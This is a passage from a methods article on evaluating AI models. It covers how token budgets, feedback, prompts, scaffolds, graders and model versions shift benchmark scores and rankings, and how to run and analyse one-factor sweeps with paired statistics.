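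With samples of this size, a single run can decide which side of the threshold a result falls on. A slope of 1 corresponds to a gain of 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling, or 1.5 runs out of 500, so one additional success in that doubling counts as a plateau and two count as continued growth. It's better to publish the number of these additional successes alongside the slope.

A flat stretch also can't rule out a later rise. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would need. This pattern held in 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, with a lot of scatter. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.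 An evaluator who counted only completed attacks and stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen a flat line at zero.

### Where the curves level off

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, applied this approach to six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same scaffold. The five main benchmarks covered command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench).

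Each model attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. In one condition, the agent was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the run. HealthBench gives partial credit, so there the agent was shown its points. In the other condition, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved.

The token caps ranged from 5 to 30 million per run. A model can't take in that much text at once, so whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model (context compaction). Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a second language model judged that the last three or more were equivalent.

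The table compares each benchmark's typical published budget with the cap in this experiment. The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column, calculated from these figures, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
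|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the token cap. The measured gain from a larger budget is small because the cap is only 1.4 times the typical budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rise more steeply on Terminal-Bench than on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain depends just as much on the starting budget. AISI's summary of this work reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens.

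The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It is based on 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is between one and two tasks. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A budget calibrated on an older model may therefore be too small for a newer one.

On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within the typical 16,000 tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed, as expected from its average slope of about 1.

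A plateau can also have opposite causes. McFadyen and colleagues included earlier results from five models on The Last Ones, scored by how many of its 32 steps an agent completed. Scores levelled off for both the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the skill to go further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. The other three models were still improving at the cap. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models, performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token count, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

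### A plateau belongs to a protocol

On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger token budget raised scores by 15.5 points when agents were told whether their answers were correct, and by 8.3 points without this feedback. With feedback, the scores of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were still rising at the budget cap. Whether a model's score plateaus on the same questions can therefore depend on the protocol.

The reasons the runs ended help explain this. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam stopped because the agent kept submitting the same answer, and only 2% used up their token budget. The flat part of that curve shows that these agents had run out of new answers, or at least of answers the judge classed as new. It can't show what they would have done with more tokens, because the rule against repetition had already ended the runs. On Terminal-Bench without feedback, 34% of runs used up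 their budget, so the cap did limit some of them.

The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. For this comparison, they counted a HealthBench conversation as solved if its score passed a fixed threshold. Using ten runs raised the HealthBench score from 0.50 to 0.78, although lengthening a single run had raised it almost not at all. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. Counting the best of ten assumes that someone can pick out the best answer, which a user often can't.

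*Interaction Scaling* (2026) used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 to compare ways of using the same token budget on 15 hard programming tasks. At 1,000 tokens, drawing several independent answers and keeping the best solved 80% of the tasks, while a single agent that revised its work in response to feedback solved 58%. At 5,000 tokens, the revising agent solved 93% and independent answers solved 78%. By 20,000 tokens, the revising agent reached at least 98%, while independent answers and reasoning without feedback both levelled off well below 100%. An evaluator who tested only reasoning without feedback could have mistaken that plateau for the model's limit.

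The scoring rule can also hide a decline. McFadyen and colleagues gave a run full credit if any submission was correct, so their curves can't fall, even if an agent replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. An evaluator who wants to know what a user would receive should also plot the final answer's score.

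### Rankings that change with the budget

If models' scores level off at different token budgets, a cap can change the models' ranking. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open-weight models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

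| Benchmark | Cap (tokens) | Best model | Score | Second model | Score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B | 48.6% | Yes |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B | 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B | 80.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B | 48.2% | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 67.1% | No |
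| GPQA-Diamond | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B | 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 13.6% | Yes, narrowly |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 50.0% | No |

Guedes de Souza and Panisson report significant reversals on all three benchmarks. The evidence is strong for GSM8K and weaker for GPQA-Diamond. On MATH-500, the new leader's advantage at 4,096 tokens could easily be due to chance.

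Much of the reordering comes from answers that the cap cut off. Qwen-3 32B writes long passages of reasoning, and on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond even the largest cap cut off 60% of its answers, against 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B. None of these caps comes close to flooding Qwen-3 32B on that benchmark. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B led at 4,096 tokens when every problem counted, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems that all four models had finished. That subset probably favours easier problems, so it doesn't show which model is better.

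Newer systems differ just as much in token use. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark of circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. The evaluator should therefore look for the budget at which each model's score plateaus and give every model the largest of these budgets.

The order of tasks can change as well. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has agents write training tasks for another model. When the time limit rose from 45 to 180 minutes, one agent, Kimi K3, improved its score from 0.184 to 0.541, and its weakest group of tasks gained the most. The agent needed the extra time to test its drafts on the other model and adjust their difficulty.

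The apparent speed of AI progress also depends on the budget. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

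### When longer reasoning does harm

Flooding assumes that the excess does no harm, but Guedes de Souza and Panisson appear to show that raising a token cap can make some answers wrong. Even after excluding answers that had been cut off, they found that a model answered between 3% and 19% of questions correctly at one cap and wrongly at a larger one, depending on the model and benchmark.

The larger cap probably didn't cause these errors. The cap only determines when the software stops the model, and it isn't part of the model's input. The experiment also set the temperature to zero, so the model should always pick its most probable next token, and an answer that was complete at 512 tokens should be identical at 1,024. The more likely explanation is small numerical differences between runs on the server. Verma saw one prompt produce different text at temperature zero just because the server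 processed it in a batch of eight. Running the models twice at the same cap would have shown how many answers change when the cap stays the same.

Forcing a model to reason for longer, rather than just allowing it to, can do harm. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish before its budget was spent. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem. Their counts of changed answers are hard to reconcile with these scores. Beyond 12,000 tokens, they list 24 changes from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong, a net loss of 55 correct answers on a 60-problem test. Their evidence of a decline is a little stronger on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1%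 at 16,000, or about five questions.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found larger effects on tasks designed to provoke them. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when they prompted it to reason more. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable. Longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

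Gema and colleagues also tested the models without specifying how long to reason, sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. This comparison is harder to interpret because difficulty with a question may cause a model to write more. On logic puzzles, Opus 4 did better when the prompt requested more reasoning, but when the prompt didn't specify a length, its longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones.

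A similar selection effect can make accuracy curves fall. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), performance often follows an inverted U as reasoning gets longer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that such curves usually average only the attempts still running at each length. Easy problems finish early and drop out, so the average falls even if no answer gets worse.

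One study interrupted six small reasoning models at regular intervals and asked for an answer, to separate the effect of continued reasoning from the effect of finished attempts leaving the group. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The attempts that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of the finished ones lowered the average by 16.8.

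Longer reasoning still did some real harm. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 points at which the same model already had the correct answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and in 348 cases all four continuations kept the right answer. Even a perfect stopping rule with access to the correct answers would have raised the model's score by only 1.8 points. Larger models might behave differently, but on this evidence too much reasoning lowers scores much less than a cap that is too low.

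The exceptions are mostly tasks that need little reasoning. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that answer questions about images generally did worse with a 300-token budget than with a larger one. On one benchmark, RealWorldQA, the larger budget did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them.

An evaluator can guard against this by raising the cap without pushing the model to use it, and by tracking the same tasks at every budget. If the final-answer score still falls as the cap rises, the extra budget is hurting performance, and the model should have a smaller one on those tasks.

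### Cost and ordinary use

A high cap often costs less than its size suggests. When Verma quadrupled the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average answer grew from 290 tokens to 293. Agents are more expensive, since a failing agent may keep working until it has used the whole budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average price, five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost around $5,000 per model.

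In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes tracking the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at small budgets, where few runs succeed, and rises again at large ones, where runs that will never succeed keep adding to the cost. At the budget where the figure is lowest, the score is generally still rising and has not reached a plateau.

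joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by researchers at METR, suggests another place to stop. An evaluator who cares about cost could let the model spend until its performance levels off or until it has cost more than a human would for the same task. The post acknowledges that many benchmark authors can't afford this.

An agent may also do no more work when the cap is high. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a model, some stop after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to score higher. Those agents have time in excess, and the evaluator would have to change the prompt or scaffold to find out whether they could use the remaining hours.

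A more basic objection is that few people will use 50 million tokens on a task, so a score at that budget doesn't describe ordinary use. Very large budgets can also make a test so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens for its regular estimates of cybersecurity ability, and even then the strongest models solve nearly all of the longest tasks.

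Reporting the whole curve answers both concerns. A company can read off the score at the budget it expects to pay for, and a regulator worried about well-funded attackers can look at the score at the largest budgets. These scores can differ greatly. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. METR describes a way to reduce the curve to one number. The evaluator finds the budget with the best trade-off between score and cost, then reports the score that, if it cost nothing, would be worth as much as that combination. This requires agreement on what each point of the score is worth.

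The curve should be reported with its conditions, including the feedback, the number of submissions and the other limits. Published results often leave out even the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks, and 42 did not state one.

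## Holding fixed what has no excess: prompts, tools, graders and model versions

A generous token budget stops tokens from limiting the score. The prompt, the scaffold, the grader and the model version still affect it, and an evaluator can't supply any of them in excess. Temperature is a similar input in chemistry. The rate constant changes with temperature, and raising the temperature doesn't remove that dependence, so chemists keep the flask at one temperature and report the rate constant for it. An evaluator can likewise use one prompt and report the score for it, but can also average over several prompts or look for the best prompt for each model.

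### Fixing, averaging and tuning

Fixing the prompt measures the difference between two models under that prompt. This takes the least work, and it is all a company needs if its product will always use the same prompt. Averaging over a sample of prompts measures the typical difference, which matters more if thousands of users will write their own. Tuning the prompt separately for each model measures the difference between the models at their best. A regulator who wants to know what a skilled user could get out of a model needs the tuned score.

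The three options can lead to different conclusions about which model is better. The scores in this example are invented, and we assume each comes from enough tasks that sampling noise doesn't matter.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 58% | 52% | 60% | 70% |
| Model Y | 64% | 66% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| X minus Y | +6 | −8 | −10 | −4 | +4 |

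An evaluator who fixes prompt 1 reports that X is 6 points better, one who averages over prompts reports that Y is 4 points better, and one who tunes the prompt reports that X is 4 points better. Each is right about the question they asked. It is a mistake, though, to fix prompt 1 because it was written first and then report that X is the better model.

Averaging over prompts also has a sampling problem. If the three prompts are a random sample of the prompts people might use, the differences of +6, −8 and −10 have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so their average has a standard error of $8.7/\sqrt{3}$, or about 5 points. Y's lead of 4 points could easily be due to which prompts the evaluator happened to pick. Running more tasks wouldn't fix this, but using about 19 prompts would reduce the standard error to 2 points.

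Tuning has the opposite bias, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If three prompts are equally good, with a true score of 60%, and the evaluator tests each on its own 150 tasks, each score has a standard error of 4 points and the highest will be about 3.4 points too high on average. With 20 prompts the excess is about 7.5 points. It is smaller if all the prompts share the same tasks. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

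The evaluator also has to put the same effort into tuning each model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulates a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on the default changed the ranking. The amount of tuning is a consumable input, so an evaluator could in principle flood it by trying more prompts until the score on fresh tasks stops rising.

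Public leaderboards typically use one fixed prompt for every model, as *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) points out. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier findings that the best templates don't carry over between models, even within one family, so a shared prompt can favor some models over others. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), tuning the instructions for each model changed which model came first on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Studies of training have the same problem, since a schedule that suits a small model may handicap a large one.

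### How much the wording matters

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence on formatting alone. The study varied details such as capital letters, line breaks and the separator after a word like "Answer", but kept the content the same. Across ten random formats on each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time.

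Those models are long obsolete. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, asked a slightly different question, which is whether a benchmark's own wording gives a biased estimate of a model's accuracy. They write the result on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's accuracy averaged over all the natural ways of asking the question, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the particular wording $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. Repeating the question in the same words averages out $\epsilon_i$ but leaves $s(x_i)$ untouched. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gives an example from genetics, where models had to pick the 20 most relevant genes from a list. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning could each produce a very stable selection over repeated runs, and yet the two selections sometimes had hardly any genes in common.

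To estimate the wording effect, Jo and Wilson gave seven open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, eight tasks made up of short questions, such as which of two words comes first alphabetically. They asked each question 20 times in its original form and once in each of 20 rewordings, and also shuffled any answer options. In 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average of the rewordings. The gap reached 15 points in either direction, with no pattern in which models gained or lost. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were steadier on the two tasks they were tested on. Their largest gap was 8 points, for GPT-4.1-mini on movie recommendations.

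Jo and Wilson call their results an upper bound because a rewording can be worse than the original, not just different. In one of their printed samples, the original question asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare", but the rewording offers "bear" or "wear", which both rhyme with it. That may be a misprint, but a real error like this would count as sensitivity to wording.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much more dramatic figures in *The Wording Effect*. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, rewriting each problem in about 20 ways, for instance by adding a persona or turning the text into a series of questions. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, but it solved every version of only 38.2% of them.

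The second number sounds alarming mainly because it requires so many correct answers in a row. A model that gets each of 21 versions right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 21 right only 34% of the time. The worst-case score also falls as the experimenter adds versions, so it can't be compared with a typical effect. Some of the rewordings may be faulty here too. In the paper's opening example, Phi-4 fails a version made up of questions, replying that it has too little information. The part the paper prints contains none of the original's measurements, so readers can't tell whether the model or the rewording was at fault. A language model checked the rewordings, but Thakur and colleagues did not measure its agreement with people.

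Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models, and measured the effects of several kinds of prompt change separately. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful kind of typo or spacing error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. An evaluator can avoid these errors by proofreading the prompt. Paraphrases are closer to the choice an evaluator faces, and the most harmful kind lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and the open models' scores by between 0 and 1.2. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, but it was running with minimal reasoning.

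A single change of any kind altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. These include swaps between neighbours with almost equal scores, and since Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, chance must account for some of the swaps. When Claude reasoned step by step before answering, its average loss from typos and similar errors fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### When the grader causes the sensitivity

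Rigid grading causes some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. A common automatic method takes the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and ignores anything the model writes. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a second language model instead compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

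This weakens the older evidence, because Sclar and colleagues mostly graded by option probabilities and Jo and Wilson extracted answers with pattern-matching rules. The grading method doesn't explain everything, though, because Thakur and colleagues used a language model as the grader and still saw many answers change. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions and the answer format, while Thakur and colleagues rewrote the problems. An evaluator with a good grader can probably worry less about the wording of the instructions than that of the questions.

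Steady averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers by hand, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On graduate-level science questions the figure was 52%.

### Being right every time

The most recent models in these wording studies date from 2025. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

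On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each of four independent questions right gets all four right only 89% of the time. The strict score, which is neither an average nor a tuned score, measures how far someone can rely on the model when every answer has to be correct. It will be lower than the average for any model that makes scattered mistakes. The strict score can't isolate the effect of wording, because the variants change other things too.

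The failure rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. A larger token budget also wouldn't remove most of the errors, because questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text questions.

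Kelly and colleagues used no scaffold. Every task is a single exchange with the model, so tools and agent software can't affect the result. This is cleaner than holding a scaffold fixed, but it only works for tasks that don't need tools.

### The same scaffold on different models

A fixed scaffold can help one model and do nothing for another. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout under four scaffolds. The scaffolds consisted only of standing instructions, with no tools or memory. One was a control, and the other three told the model to ask clarifying questions first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer.

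Each model received 15 medical, legal and technical requests under each scaffold, for a total of 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 requests left out information the model needed. Two raters scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities, without knowing which scaffold had produced it. The table gives the average scores on those 12 requests for helping the user verify the answer.

| Model | Control | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help to verify |
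|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The instruction to help with verification raised Claude's score to the maximum in all 12 transcripts but did not change GPT-4o's score. Llama's score was highest with no special instructions, although the differences between its scaffolds were not statistically significant ($p = 0.063$).

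Twelve transcripts per cell is very few. The effect on Claude is so large that the small sample hardly matters, but the results for the other two models can't rule out moderate effects, and a fall from 1.25 to 0.42 on a two-point scale would be substantial if it were real. Settings also differed between models, with GPT-4o at a temperature of zero and the others at their defaults. The raters scored how the models responded, not whether they could do a task, so the experiment is evidence that scaffolds and models interact, but it doesn't estimate how much a scaffold changes a capability score.

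As with prompts, the ranking can depend on which scaffold the evaluator holds fixed. In this test, Claude would have come out far ahead of Llama if the scaffold had been fixed at "help to verify", but behind it under the control.

### What changes while nominally fixed

Recording a setting doesn't guarantee that it stays the same. A chemist can check the temperature during a run, but an evaluator who uses a model over the internet sees only its name and its answers.

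**Model updates.** A provider can replace the model behind a name without changing the name. Many providers also offer dated versions, and Romanou and colleagues specify that they used gpt-5-2025-08-07. Where no dated version exists, the evaluator can rerun a fixed set of control questions at the start and end of the experiment. Suppose there are 200 questions and 8% of the answers normally change between identical runs, half in each direction. Chance alone then moves the score by about 2 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points would be good evidence of an update, but a drop of 2 would not.

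**Outputs at temperature zero.** A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, because computers round the results of their arithmetic and the order of addition can therefore matter. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Repeated runs are therefore still needed at temperature zero.

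An agent's search results depend on the day it runs, because pages disappear, search engines reorder their results, and someone may publish the answers to the benchmark. An evaluator who tests one model in March and another in June has therefore changed the tool as well as the model. Saving the pages and serving the same copies to every model solves this, as long as the collection contains the pages that different agents might request. If the task requires the live web, the evaluator should at least run all the models over the same days.

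A language model that grades answers can vary from run to run and can change when its provider updates it. In *Socio-Foundation* (2026), a grader scored the same human conversations five times and gave them 90.0, 92.0, 90.0, 90.5 and 91.0 out of 100, so a one-point difference between two models would mean little under that grader. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of how robots behave around people, regraded 273 recorded episodes, and every outcome was the same. Repeatable grades can still be wrong, and the *LUDIUS* grader agreed with the majority of three human raters on about 90% of the items they checked.

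Whether replacing the grader with a different model matters depends on what it has to grade. Hua and colleagues swapped Gemini 2.0 Flash for GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice science questions, and no model's average score moved by more than 0.8 points. Thakur and colleagues included open-ended mathematics as well. When they replaced both the grader and the model that checked the rewordings, the share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording dropped from 45.9% to 36.2%. The models' ranking by fragility hardly changed. A new grader can therefore make scores incomparable with earlier ones even if the ranking stays the same.

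Regrading saved answers separates a change in the grader from a change in the model. In a hypothetical example, an old model scored 60% under the old grader and a new model scores 67% under the new one. If the old model's saved answers score 64% under the new grader, then 4 of the 7 points come from the grader and 3 from the model.

### The record to keep

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes between running the same prompt again, which tests whether a result is repeatable, and changing the wording or settings, which tests whether it is robust. Other people need a complete record to do either. *EvalSafetyGap* requires at least the exact template, the settings that control how the model picks tokens, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. An agent evaluation needs a few more entries.

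| Input | What to record | What the record makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version name, dates of the first and last run, control-question scores | Noticing an update partway through |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, random seed if available, every limit | Repeating the run |
| Prompt | Full text including standing instructions and worked examples, order of answer options, all variants tried and how the final score combines them | Telling a fixed score from an averaged or tuned one |
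| Scaffold | Code version, its own limits, any changes made for one model | Finding hidden caps |
| Tools | Versions, network access, saved copies of pages and search results | Giving a later model the same information |
| Grader | Model version, grading instructions, repeat grades, a sample checked by hand | Regrading old answers |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, excluded tasks and the reasons | Comparing scores on the same tasks |
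| Logs | Complete transcripts, raw answers, errors, reruns | Checking any of the above |

The entry for the prompt should include the variants that scored badly. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the published score came from the only prompt the evaluator tried or from the best of fifty. The wording should also stay the same when others reuse the benchmark. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how much the alien creatures a model invents differ from familiar ones, found that rewording the request changed the scores and only partly preserved the ranking. It advises against comparing results from different wordings.

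Vishwarupe and colleagues also recommend that evaluators narrow the headline claim to match what was recorded, by naming the scaffold and the conditions of use alongside the model. In the invented example above, evaluators would report that X beats Y by 6 points with prompt 1, and leave open which model is better with other prompts.

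## Running the sweep and estimating the effect

In a one-factor sweep, the evaluator tests several values of the input under study while keeping every other input at its recorded setting. Chemists do the same when they repeat a flooded run at several levels of B. Scores are much noisier than rate constants, though, so effects are harder to tell from chance.

### The procedure

1. Choose at least three levels. For quantities such as tokens or worked examples, space them by a roughly constant multiple, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
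2. Use the same tasks at every level.
3. Run each task several times at each level.
4. Randomise the order of the runs.
5. Write down the analysis before starting.
6. Report the score at every level as a curve, with its uncertainty.

Spacing the levels by a constant multiple makes sense because going from 1 worked example to 2 probably matters more than going from 99 to 100. Levels of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 would cover only a fivefold range and miss whatever happens below 20. The larger sets of examples should contain the smaller ones, or the sweep will change which examples the model sees as well as how many.

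Running the levels in random order protects against anything that drifts during the experiment. If all the low-level runs finish before the high-level ones start, a model update in between looks like an effect of the input. Server load may matter too, since *infrastructure noise*, a summary of a post by Anthropic, reports anecdotal evidence that pass rates vary with the time of day. A simple way to randomise is to take one task at a time and run it at every level of the input, close together in time and in random order.

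The written plan should name the main comparison, the smallest effect that would matter, the number of tasks and runs, and how timeouts and crashes count. Otherwise, evaluators who have seen the scores can easily drop a few awkward runs or pick the pair of levels that differ most.

### Why the tasks should be the same

In this invented example, an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks with 3 worked examples in the prompt, then the same 200 tasks with 30. Each task gets one run at each level.

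| | Solved with 30 examples | Failed with 30 examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved with 3 examples** | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| **Failed with 3 examples** | 26 | 64 | 90 |
| **Total** | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The score rises from 55% to 63%, an effect of 8 points. The standard error measures how much an estimate like this would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the experiment with new tasks of the same kind. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, it is

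$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200} + \frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −1.6 to 17.6 points, so the effect could be zero.

But the samples aren't independent, because a task that is hard with 3 examples is usually hard with 30. A paired analysis takes the difference for each task, which is +1 for the 26 tasks solved only at the high level, −1 for the 10 solved only at the low level, and 0 for the other 164. The standard error of the average difference is

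$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{26 + 10 - \frac{(26-10)^2}{200}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points. The interval now runs from 2.2 to 13.8 points and excludes zero. An evaluator who used different tasks at each level would need about 550 per level to match this precision.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. Pairing improves precision more when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated across questions. A sweep compares a model with itself at different levels of one input, so the correlation should be high.

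In the example, the separate intervals for the two scores overlap (48% to 62% and 56% to 70%), so a reader might conclude from the curve that the input made no difference. The evaluator should therefore also plot the paired difference from a baseline level, with its own interval.

The 10 tasks that the model solved only with 3 examples don't show that extra examples hurt. With one run per level, a task that the model solves half the time will often be solved only at that level by chance.

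### More runs or more tasks

A score varies for two reasons. A different set of tasks might have been easier or harder, and the same model might have done better or worse on another run of the same tasks. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving task $i$, the variance of a score from $N$ tasks with $K$ runs each is

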